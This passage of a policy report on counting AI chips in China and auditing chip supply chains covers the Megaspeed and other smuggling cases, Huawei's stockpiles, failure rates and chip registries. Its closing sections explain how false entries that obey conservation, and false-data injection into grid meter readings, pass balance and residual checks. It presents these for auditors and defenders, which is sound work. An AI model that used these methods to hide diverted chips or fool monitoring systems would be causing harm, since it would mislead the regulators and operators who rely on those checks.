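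- 237,000 ÷ 55% utilisation ≈ 431,000 chips for running models
- 431,000 + 128,000 for training ≈ 558,000 chips
- 558,000 ÷ 20% of the whole fleet in operation ≈ 2.8 million

Corvino quotes Zakaria's total as 2.7 million. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* later gave the two results as 2.5 to 2.8 million.

Neither writer had seen the other's number, but the last step of Corvino's calculation divides by 20%, which multiplies the result by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and from ranges that other people had proposed. The answer would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

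That 20% may not be independent of the supply count either. Working out what share of China's chips is working requires knowing how many chips China has. If the people Corvino consulted had a published chip count in mind, dividing the number of working chips by their percentage would tend to reproduce that count.

The calculation also counts idle chips twice. Corvino defines the 20% as the share of all the chips China has ever bought that are in use at a given moment. But the 558,000 already includes idle chips, because the first step allowed for chips that wait between requests, and the training chips work only about four months a year. On average, about 237,000 chips are running models and 34,000 are training them at any moment. Dividing the total of these by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published figure.

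The definition also covers only chips that China has bought, whereas a third of Zakaria's total is rented. Without the rented chips, the supply count is 1.8 million, while the other method gives either 1.4 or 2.8 million, depending on how one reads the 20%. These figures still agree fairly well for such rough estimates, but less closely than 2.7 and 2.8 million.

If both published ranges are 90% intervals and the errors are independent, even two sound methods would agree to within 4% only about one time in fifteen.

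Zakaria's count also provides little check on Epoch AI's figures. Its numbers for legal purchases and Huawei's chips, which total about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, come largely from Epoch AI's data. The smuggling estimate is more independent, but Zakaria raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting servers.

Readers of the articles suggested two other checks, which give different totals. In a comment on ChinaTalk, one reader calculated that China would need 7.3 million H100-equivalents to process 140 trillion tokens (pieces of text) a day, as officials claim it does. Another, commenting on Zakaria's article, cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. One petaflop is a million billion operations per second. That capacity equals about 1.6 million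 H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, which is close to Zakaria's 1.8 million for chips inside China, but only 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit operations.

Smuggled and rented chips make up 52% of Zakaria's total. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, similarly puts them at almost half of China's computing capacity. Zakaria asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their capacity serves companies based in China, and none would say.

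## How many chips disappear through resale and diversion?

Smuggling usually starts with an ordinary sale. A company buys chips lawfully, then resells some without telling the original seller or any government. Resale is common and mostly legal, but an unreported resale is a connection missing from the auditor's diagram.

Suppose node A sells x chips to node B and neither reports the sale. A's unexplained difference is +x, because the chips have left its stock, and B's is −x, because B holds chips it never recorded receiving. An auditor who can count the chips at both nodes will find two equal and opposite gaps, which are fairly easy to recognise. If B is in Shenzhen and refuses to admit auditors, the auditor sees only A's shortage.

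### Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips

The best-known shortage of this kind is at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that US authorities are investigating. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes the figures from a Bloomberg investigation. Between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion. Nvidia catalogued servers and racks at its sites equivalent to some 86,000. With no opening stock and no declared shipments or scrap, the node balance is:

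0 + 136,000 − 0 − 0 − 86,000 = 50,000

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US and local law, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Nvidia's replies have changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, reports that in mid-November 2025 Nvidia said its inventory checks had found everything in place. In December it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but it did not say how many chips. Fifty thousand chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators, two of which said they had no Megaspeed hardware.

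Bloomberg reported another discrepancy in November 2026. Nvidia had told US officials that Megaspeed bought 50,000 fewer chips through hardware partners than it actually had. If these are the same 50,000 chips, the first checks may have found nothing wrong because the chips were not on the list.

Timing could account for part of the gap. According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If the 136,000 figure includes these chips and Nvidia compiled its catalogue before they arrived, the real gap is about 32,500. If the figure excludes them, there are another 17,544 chips to locate.

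A gap of this size could also arise if the import records counted both dies in each of 50,000 Blackwell chips, but this looks unlikely. Megaspeed would then have paid $4.6 billion for 86,000 chips, or about $53,500 each, while the newer GB300s cost it only about $44,900 each.

The GB300s arrived five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales to Megaspeed. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an $804 million order for GB300s from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker on a US blacklist. The November imports were worth $787 million, about 2% less than the order, so they may well be the same hardware. Even if a chip designer stops its own shipments, a server maker that already has the chips can still sell them.

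The order comes from internal records that Reuters reviewed. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports a total of about $13.3 billion in those records for 2024 and 2025, nearly three times the known imports. However, that total mixes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, and the records include about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries. Dividing the total by a price per chip would therefore not give a valid chip count.

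Two of the records give quantities. InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026) reports that they cover 615 systems for $2.12 billion and 440 systems for $1.52 billion, both for Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba. Each system cost about $3.45 million, which suggests racks of 72 chips. Together the systems would hold about 76,000 chips, or fewer if some appear in both records. But Apex was renting capacity, and the documents do not identify the final users or show that any hardware reached China.

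No court has decided whether the chips were diverted. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement that Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and that the Justice Department now leads a criminal one. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) found no reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia as of 11 November. Prosecutors have since subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in probe*.

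On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on the Entity List, which names foreign firms that need a licence to buy American technology. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but no actual instance. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never broke US export rules.

The Ministry of Home Affairs (2026), in *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang*, describes companies under investigation that had exported servers through Singapore to Malaysia. Police could not tell from declarations made in Singapore whether the servers had then gone elsewhere, so they asked for records from the countries where the servers had started and ended their journey. An auditor would need the same mirror comparison, using records from at least three governments. In February 2026, police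 concluded that they had too little evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed any offence over the declarations. The investigation of the company continues.

### Charges and admissions

According to the joint statement, 17 defendants have been charged in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The number of chips in a plea agreement is better evidence than the number in an indictment, because a defendant who pleads guilty admits the offence, while an indictment only alleges it. The chip counts below are Epoch AI's.

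| Case | Chips | Legal position | Node with the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro employees | About 80,000 | Charges; the co-founder pleaded not guilty | The front company that received the servers |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | Investigation; no charges reported by 11 November 2026 | Megaspeed |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Plea agreement | Hao Global |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | Charges | ALX Solutions, in California |

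Hao Global's chips came from an American sale. According to The Wire China, a defendant named Hsu first agreed to buy more than 7,000 chips from the computer maker Lenovo through Hao Global, for around $160 million. According to the plea agreement, 1,776 are believed to have reached China. Lenovo says the buyer falsified its identity and paperwork, and nothing in the court documents suggests Lenovo took part. Lenovo's chip records would have balanced, because any chips it delivered went to the customer on the invoice. Only a stock count at Hao Global, or at the site where it claimed to be installing the chips, would have found them missing.

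The ALX Solutions case also began with a company in the United States. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with shipping chips to China through freight forwarders in Malaysia and Singapore. A forwarder only passes goods on, so its account can balance even when there is a shortage in the account of the company that hired it.

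Law enforcement stopped some shipments before they arrived. Fortune (2026) describes two alleged attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100s and the other 50 H200s, which the government is asking a court to let it keep. A chip account should record seized chips as a transfer to the government, or they will look like a successful theft.

### Epoch AI's estimate from diversion

Epoch AI starts from these cases to estimate how much computing capacity smugglers took into China in 2024 and 2025. It reasons that every smuggled chip leaves a legitimate supply chain and reaches a buyer in China, so it estimates the flow once at each end. In node-balance terms, it looks for a shortage outside China and a matching surplus inside it.

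For the diversion side, the calculation is roughly:

smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

The allegations on Epoch AI's list total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, excluding attempts known to have failed. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of that computing capacity, and Hao Global, which has a plea agreement, accounts for 0.6%.

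The researchers then discount the allegations by assuming that reporting is about 80% accurate overall and giving each large case its own range. For Super Micro, they assume that between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion worth of servers went to China. For Megaspeed, the range starts at zero.

Finally, Epoch AI divides by the share of smuggling that journalists and prosecutors have detected. Nobody knows that share, so it uses a median of about 25%, partly because about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud is detected. It expects a higher rate than for drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can often uncover earlier shipments.

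The result is a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Multiplying 530,000 by 25% gives about 130,000, so on this estimate rather less than half the alleged capacity really reached China. Holding that 130,000 fixed shows how much depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | H100-equivalents smuggled |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
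| 25% | 530,000 |
| 60% | 220,000 |
| 80% | 170,000 |

Epoch AI gives its 90% range for the detection rate as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note. With the wider range, the detection rate alone can change the estimate eightfold, while the whole published range for diversion is only about ninefold. Learning what happened to Megaspeed's chips would help little unless it also showed how many similar companies have gone unnoticed.

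Epoch AI also writes that the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its diversion figures alone do not support that much confidence. If they follow a lognormal curve (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the chance of a total below 300,000 is about one in five.

### The same flow from the buyers' end

Sellers of smuggled chips in China are fairly easy to find, because Chinese law does not forbid selling them and sellers want customers. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops claiming to sell the chips.

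Epoch AI estimates the number of smuggled chips by first multiplying the number of vendors by the chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors. Sales per vendor range from about 200 to 12,000 chips, and the estimate allows for higher volumes during the H20 ban of April–July 2025. It then divides by about 82%, the share of smuggled chips that pass through such vendors, because some buyers arrange their own deliveries.

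The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale give about 75 vendors selling 1,565 chips each. That is 118,000 chips in total, or about 144,000 after the last step. A few very large vendors would make the total much higher, and Epoch AI can't tell how many there are. For both years combined, the vendor-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

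The researchers combine the two estimates by averaging random draws from each distribution, giving more weight to diversion. Still, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure. Both distributions have long upper tails, so an average of two draws often includes one very large number, which raises the median.

Averaging also narrows the range, to between 290,000 and 1.6 million, because independent errors partly cancel. Weighting the diversion estimate at 60% and the resale estimate at 40%, with independent draws, gives almost exactly the published result. If the two estimates were always too high or too low together, the same weights would give a median of about 600,000 and a range of about 200,000 to 1.9 million.

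Epoch AI's two tables aren't fully independent. Five cases appear in both, but they total only about 9,200 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the allegations. There may be a larger overlap involving the Financial Times' report that China received more than $1 billion of smuggled chips during the H20 ban. Some of those chips were in Supermicro servers, and Epoch AI says it can't tell how many of them are also covered by the later indictment.

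A mirror comparison is meant to find the same chips on both sides, but it can mislead if both sides also share the same mistakes. If a broker exaggerated an order to a journalist, for instance, the exaggeration would raise both estimates and make them seem to confirm each other. The top of each range is also nine or ten times the bottom, so the two would overlap even if one of them were badly wrong.

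### Rival estimates

CNAS, a Washington think tank, had made a similar estimate for 2024. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) models two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots of chips from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company, buy chips in large volumes directly from server makers and re-export only some of them. An auditor would find the second route harder to spot, because the company has a real data centre to show visitors.

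CNAS's median estimate was around 140,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. As a rough check, its researchers found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Two dealers may also list the same shipment, so some chips may be counted twice.

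Epoch AI compares its results with CNAS's and with the ChinaTalk count described earlier:

| | CNAS, 2024 | Epoch AI, 2024 | ChinaTalk, 2024–25 | Epoch AI, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 | 169,000 | 378,000 | 466,000 |
| 90% range | 17,000–772,000 | 66,000–440,000 | 191,000–1,012,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 159,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Over the two years, Epoch AI counts 23% more chips than ChinaTalk but 47% more computing capacity. The capacity gap is larger because Epoch AI assumes a smuggled mix with more H100s and H200s in 2024, and more Blackwells in 2025, than the other two estimates do. A balance that counts chips rather than computing capacity would not show this disagreement about the mix.

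The agreement among the chip estimates is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's 2024 figure, and Epoch AI modeled its resale calculation on CNAS's and reused several of its ranges. If CNAS was wrong about how much a typical vendor sells, the other estimates are probably wrong in the same direction.

### Chips in trade and university records

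C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions instead of extrapolating. It found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were part of much larger contracts, and the sellers were companies without credentials.

A balance would show the gap at those sellers. They delivered chips that no authorised supplier had recorded sending them, so their unexplained difference would be negative. The universities' accounts would balance, since they received and kept the chips they paid for.

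C4ADS also found 50 shipments of restricted chips, together worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It describes them as diverted based on trade data, not court findings. Since the exports appear in that data, the exporters' accounts might balance too. The gap would be earlier in the supply chain, at whichever buyer had promised to keep the chips and could no longer show that it had them.

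At the universities' average price of about $30,000, the 50 shipments would contain about 440 chips. Adding the 56 university purchases brings the count to about 500, or 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of 466,000. C4ADS says its count almost certainly understates the flow, because it includes only chips named in the documents. The count is good evidence that these routes exist, but it can't show whether the true total is nearer 200,000 or a million.

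### Two seizures at Kuala Lumpur airport

On 5 June 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free-trade zone of the country's main airport. The customs declaration described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit point, according to The Straits Times. On 15 October, officers at the same airport seized another 30 servers. Fortune reports that customs suspects one syndicate was behind five attempts, including these two. In each case, officials called in a Malaysian company to help with the investigation but did not name the servers' origin or final destination.

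The two shipments were worth similar amounts, 52.9 million and about 50 million ringgit, although the first contained more than twice as many servers. The value per server was about 735,000 ringgit in June and 1.67 million in October, so the second batch probably had newer or more complete hardware. If every server held eight chips, officers seized 816 chips.

Neither shipment had to appear in Malaysia's national account, because both were goods in transit. The gap would have been at the company that sent the servers. Its stock would have fallen by 72 servers in one case and 30 in the other, while its export records listed components instead. An auditor could also treat the free-trade zone as a separate node, but that would work only if officers opened the boxes on the way in, because the false label was already on them.

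### American buyers with Chinese owners

In November 2026, CBS News investigated chips sold inside the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that some US-based companies with Chinese owners later leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. This is a journalistic finding, not a criminal conviction, and such sales or leases may be lawful.

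The node to check is the American buyer. If the buyer sold chips abroad without reporting the sale, a stock count there would find chips missing, as it would have at Hao Global. If the buyer leased the chips out, the auditor would need a location account for chips shipped abroad and a chip-hour account, listing customers by name, for chips used over the internet.

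## Which stocks and repurposed hardware escape the count?

A chip account can fail to balance even if nobody smuggles anything. Chips wait in warehouses, some companies stocked up before controls began, and hardware that one owner has written off may still work for the next. An auditor who can't recognise these cases will either accuse honest companies or start ignoring gaps.

### Chips on the way

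Suppose every chip takes one quarter to get from its maker's books to its buyer's, and shipments, measured in computing power, grow 2.5-fold a year, roughly their growth rate since 2024. Shipments then grow by a factor of 2.5^(1/4), or about 1.26, each quarter. Buyers record this quarter what makers shipped last quarter, so shipments exceed receipts by about 26% for as long as the growth continues. At any moment, about a fifth of all the computing power ever shipped is still on its way. Halving the delay would cut the excess to about 12%.

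Much of this growth comes from faster chips rather than more of them. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025 and will sell 5.9 million in 2026, an increase of 31%. In a count of whole chips, the same one-quarter delay produces an excess of only 7%.

The gap is much larger for a new model, because its shipments start from zero. With a one-quarter delay, buyers would record none of the chips shipped in the model's first quarter until the next quarter. An auditor who balances each model separately should therefore expect a large gap at every launch, and should worry only if it fails to close.

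### Racks without electricity

Chips can sit unused after delivery. TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026) describes internal Amazon emails obtained by Business Insider. Amazon's cloud division expected to receive about $5 billion worth of racks with Nvidia's GB300 chips in August 2026, and about $3 billion worth each month after that. Some of its American sites didn't have enough power to run them, so it stored racks in intermediate warehouses. An Amazon spokesperson called this "best business practice".

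Megaspeed paid about $45,000 for each of its GB300s. If Amazon paid the same price and deliveries went to plan, it would have received about 310,000 chips between August and November, but only Amazon knows how many are running.

Amazon also changed when it takes ownership of racks. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn (2026) reports that Amazon used to pay once the equipment was installed, but now takes ownership before the racks reach the data centre. This transfers racks from the suppliers' stock to Amazon's earlier than before, with no physical movement. An auditor would see a burst of extra deliveries in the month of the switch, which may account for part of the larger August figure.

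Another deal would have the opposite effect. According to the same article, Amazon wants to sell about $8 billion worth of Nvidia chips to outside investors and rent them back. About 180,000 chips would leave Amazon's ownership account, but its location and use accounts would not change.

Microsoft, like Amazon, has had idle stock. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that he had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can’t plug in", TechRadar reported. A year later, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus of servers that sellers had been unable to sell. Idle chips can therefore be at several nodes, including both buyers and sellers.

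Stored chips use no electricity, so estimates based on power capacity leave them out, while estimates based on sales include them. Subtracting the power-based estimate from the sales-based one gives a rough figure for chips in storage, but that figure would also include any diverted chips. Guesses about idle stock can dominate an estimate, as they did in ChinaTalk's demand-based calculation.

Stored chips are also easier to steal unnoticed. If a running server disappears, a customer's job stops, but a crate of chips can be missing from a warehouse for months before anyone goes to install them.

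### Huawei's dies and memory

In 2024 Huawei stockpiled large quantities of dies and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC had officially made the dies for another Chinese company, Sophgo. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that reverse engineering showed the dies matched those in Huawei's Ascend 910B. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, reported the matter to the authorities and says it complied with all regulations. TSMC's own account would have balanced, as Lenovo's would have in the Hao Global case.

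*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, puts the number of dies at more than 2.9 million. According to TrendForce, sources of the think tank CSIS put it at more than 2 million. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two dies, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.45 million chips by the first estimate or 1 million by the second, before packaging losses.

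Huawei had months to buy memory before American restrictions took effect. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* quotes CSIS as saying that the planned restrictions leaked in August 2024 but began only in December. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million memory stacks. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of them directly, most in the last month before the deadline.

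Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory Huawei still had at the start of 2026. Its calculation is a node balance, shown here in stacks of 16 gigabytes:

| | Million stacks |
|---|---|
| Collected in China before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 Ascend 910Bs | −1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 Ascend 910Cs | −6.1 |
| Left for 2026 | 2.8 |

The amounts used include memory lost when packaging fails, which Epoch AI assumes happens one time in five. At eight stacks per chip and the same failure rate, the 2.8 million stacks left over are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If Huawei got 90% of the stacks instead of 80%, it had enough left for about 410,000 chips.

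Patel and colleagues expected China's stock of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025 and its stock of TSMC dies by about June 2026. Epoch AI expects the memory to run out during 2026.

A stockpile like this upsets the balance twice. While Huawei is filling it, components go into China and too few chips come out, which looks like a shortage. When Huawei draws on it, chips come out even though no components are going in.

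An auditor who opens a memory account for Huawei on 1 January 2025 without records of earlier stock might enter an opening stock of zero. Recorded receipts would also be close to zero, because the controls are in force by then. Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would ship 653,000 910Cs that year, and those chips contain about 5.2 million stacks. The account would therefore show an unexplained surplus of at least 5.2 million stacks. Most of them were imported before the ban, but the surplus would look like smuggling on an enormous scale or the output of a secret memory factory. If the auditor had opened the account a year earlier and recorded the imports, the 2024 shortage and the 2025 surplus would largely have cancelled out.

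Taking chips apart can reveal where their components came from. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that the research firm TechInsights found TSMC dies and an older type of memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in several of Huawei's 910Cs. This is strong evidence that stocks of these components existed, but a few samples can't show how large they were.

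AI chips need both dies and memory, so the scarcer component limits production. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough memory Huawei could have made 1,175,000 chips in 2025 instead of 805,000. That would leave unused dies for about 370,000 chips. If Huawei later obtained memory for them, its output could rise sharply without its foundries processing more wafers.

### Chips that China makes itself

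When a Chinese foundry makes a chip for a Chinese buyer, there is no foreign customs record to use in a mirror comparison. ChinaTalk's figures for ten Chinese designers add up to about 2.4 million chips, mostly through 2025. Huawei's chips make up about half of that number but 78% of the computing capacity. Alibaba's chip unit sold an estimated 470,000 chips, each equivalent to 0.15 of an H100. Epoch AI's component data omit designers including Huawei and Cambricon.

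Outside estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. For 2024, Blablová and Rahman cite a report of 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, while Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascends, most of them 910Bs. Knowing the capacity of SMIC, China's leading foundry, would not resolve the disagreement. Patel and colleagues think SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies with a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity, so a small change in how it allocates that capacity would greatly change the number of AI chips.

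SMIC also has many unfinished chips at any time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A production line that finishes 50,000 chips a month would have 400,000 in progress if each chip took eight months, and 150,000 if each took three.

High-bandwidth memory used to be a better guide to Huawei's output, but it is becoming less reliable. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign memory Huawei would make only about 300,000 Ascends in 2026. Epoch AI now estimates 1.5 million:

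| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | The 2024 store and memory smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Memory smuggled in 2026 |

Half of these chips use no high-bandwidth memory. They have half the memory bandwidth of a 910C but are still AI chips. An auditor who estimated Huawei's maximum output from the supply of high-bandwidth memory would miss all 750,000.

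### Rebuilt cards and salvaged parts

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* would probably leave gaming cards out of a chip registry. It says that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips, and are arguably better value. But it also says that there are probably too few of them to build a large secret stockpile, and that a buyer who took a large share would probably attract attention. If necessary, distributors could be asked to prove that a random sample of their cards went to ordinary consumers.

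The exemption would give people a reason to rebuild cards. A workshop can move the processor from a gaming card to a new board, add memory and fit a server cooler. If it sells 8,000 converted cards and declares them as AI hardware, its unexplained difference is −8,000, because it has shipped AI chips that it never received. The auditor could fix this by treating the workshop as a manufacturer and recording the 8,000 as chips made, along with the serial numbers of the original processors. ChinaTalk's count of China's chips has no line for converted cards.

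Salvaged memory has caused a similar problem. According to Patel and colleagues, after the controls began, companies such as CoAsia Electronics and Faraday supplied China with non-functional chips that had high-bandwidth memory attached. A chip account would treat these as worthless scrap, but the buyers wanted the memory. Patel and colleagues believed this trade had stopped by September 2025, after SemiAnalysis exposed it.

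Epoch AI describes the two companies' smuggling as alleged. It estimates the volume by treating their unusually high revenue as sales of restricted memory at $15 per gigabyte. For 2025, this gives about 24 million gigabytes, worth $360 million, which is enough for about 150,000 910Cs after packaging losses. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and a distributor's revenue can rise for innocent reasons. To follow such a shipment, an auditor would have to enter it twice, as scrap in the chip account and as usable stock in the memory account.

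Scrapped servers can also contain working chips. If a cloud provider discards 800 eight-chip servers because one chip in each has failed, a dealer can remove the 5,600 working chips and fill 700 servers with them. The provider would record 6,400 retired chips, although only 800 had stopped working.

Refurbishment can instead cause overcounting. If a manufacturer repairs a returned chip and resells it under a new serial number, the sales total includes the same chip twice.

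### Failure, retirement and scrap

Public estimates often ignore broken chips. ChinaTalk, for example, says that its total for China makes no deduction for chips that have burnt out.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) cites one of the few public failure figures, Meta's 419 hardware failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s. That is about one failure per 50,000 chip-hours, or about 17 a year for every 100 chips. But a hardware failure may be a bad cable or a repairable fault, so the share of chips that fail permanently each year is probably much lower.

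An auditor needs to know what share of failures destroy a chip. At Meta's failure rate, the cloud in the earlier example, with 267,000 chips, would have about 46,000 failures a year. It would lose about 4,600 chips if one failure in ten destroys a chip, and about 2,300 if one in twenty does. A dishonest cloud with the lower loss rate could claim the higher one and sell about 2,300 working chips a year off the books.

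The number of chips still working becomes more uncertain as they age. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 198,000 A100s before the controls of October 2022. After five years, about 179,000 would still work if 2% failed permanently each year, but only about 145,000 if 6% did. The difference of about 34,000 chips is larger than the number of chips in many smuggling cases.

Age alone is a poor reason to remove a chip from the account. Wallstreetcn quotes a Goldman Sachs trader who wrote in October 2026 that old A100s were still earning good rents. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020, so an auditor who assumed a five-year lifespan would remove chips that customers are still paying to use.

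A write-off is also weak evidence that a chip is gone. The H20s that Nvidia wrote off in April 2025 still existed, and the US government approved H20 sales again four months later.

For chips with built-in compliance hardware, *International Security Applications* suggests sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction. The same rule would work for ordinary chips. A chip would stay in its owner's account until the facility had received it and checked its serial number, so the owner couldn't remove it from the account by declaring it broken. The facility would also have to destroy or record the memory.

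### The opening census

*International Security Applications* proposes measuring the opening stock with a census of existing chips, based on chipmakers' records and any government registries. It predicts very high coverage, because a fairly small number of multinational companies hold most of the chips in a limited number of large data centres, and export controls already require them to keep records. It recommends a fairly low threshold for registration, since a larger registry costs little to run and makes it much easier to extend oversight to weaker chips later.

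Even a census with very high coverage would miss a lot of computing power. If the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, a census that finds 95% of them misses 1 million, and one that finds 99% misses 200,000. According to the paper, perfect coverage would be very difficult, partly because governments could press companies to falsify their records, but the uncounted computing power should shrink until it is comparable to other marginal sources, such as gaming cards.

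A census of finished chips would have missed Huawei's dies and memory, so it should also cover major components. Owners of undeclared chips could hide them if given a few weeks' notice of the census, just as companies used a few weeks' notice to rush to buy memory in December 2024.

Old chips that a census missed could still be useful if pooled. Rahman argues that newer training methods, which need far less communication between chips, could let a developer spread a large training run over many small sites and include older hardware. Distributed training is less efficient, so it takes more chips in total, which makes it harder to hide from a registry that covers most of the world's stock. Rahman therefore recommends chip registries, whistleblower programmes and inspections, with registration thresholds based on memory as well as computing power. An 80-gigabyte A100 counts as about a third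 of an H100 but has as much memory, so a threshold based on H100-equivalents alone would leave a much larger store of A100s unregistered than their usefulness for training justifies.

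## What can a balanced account fail to detect?

A node balance can't detect careful falsification, because it tests only whether the entries agree with one another, not whether they are true. Forgotten stockpiles and honest mistakes, by contrast, usually leave a gap in the account.

In the earlier 100,000-chip example, the reseller received 18,000 chips, shipped 12,000 and held 2,000, which left 4,000 unexplained. If it instead reports a closing stock of 6,000, its account balances (18,000 − 12,000 − 6,000 = 0), and so does the account for the whole system.

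The reseller could also invent a sale. If it claims to have shipped 16,000 chips and the buyer confirms receiving 16,000, a mirror comparison of their books shows no discrepancy. But the buyer must then account for 4,000 chips that never arrived by overstating its own stock, claiming to have scrapped them or naming a customer outside the account.

### False entries that obey conservation

The matrix equation for that example was u = A f − Δs, where u lists the unexplained differences, A the supply links, f the flows and Δs the changes in stock. If somebody adds false amounts g to the flows and h to the stock changes, the differences become:

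A (f + g) − (Δs + h) = u + (A g − h)

When A g = h, the false entries themselves satisfy conservation, so they leave the difference at every node unchanged. For example, three firms could report any amount of invented trade in a circle among themselves without changing any balance.

The same rule applies to the reseller's false stock once the theft is counted as an outflow. The reseller's books omit the 4,000 chips that left the warehouse and list 4,000 chips as still there, so the two errors cancel.

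False transfers between nodes can't hide a loss on their own, because transfers cancel when the auditor adds up all the nodes. To make the whole system balance, somebody must also falsify a stock, production, retirements or a flow across the outer boundary. An auditor who can check only a few figures should start with those figures.

### False readings in electricity grids

Grid operators have the same problem with their meters. They can't measure everything, so a program works out the state of the grid, mainly the timing of the voltage at each junction, that best fits the available readings. In the simplified linear version:

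z = H x + e

The readings are modeled as z = Hx + e, where z is the list of readings, x is the state, H is a matrix that describes the network, and e is the measurement error. The program calculates a best estimate x̂ of the state and raises an alarm if the residual, z − Hx̂, is too large. Chemical engineers use much the same test to find gross errors in their flow meters.

In 2009 the computer scientists Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed that an attacker who knows H can defeat this test. The attacker picks any false change c in the state and adds H c to the readings. The estimate moves to x̂ + c, and the residual becomes:

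(z + H c) − H (x̂ + c) = z − H x̂

The residual hasn't changed, so no alarm sounds, although the operators now see a false picture of the grid.

If 50 megawatts flow into a junction and 30 and 20 flow out, an attacker who changes only the inflow reading, from 50 to 60, creates a gap of 10 megawatts. If the attacker also changes the outflow reading of 30 to 40, the readings balance again.

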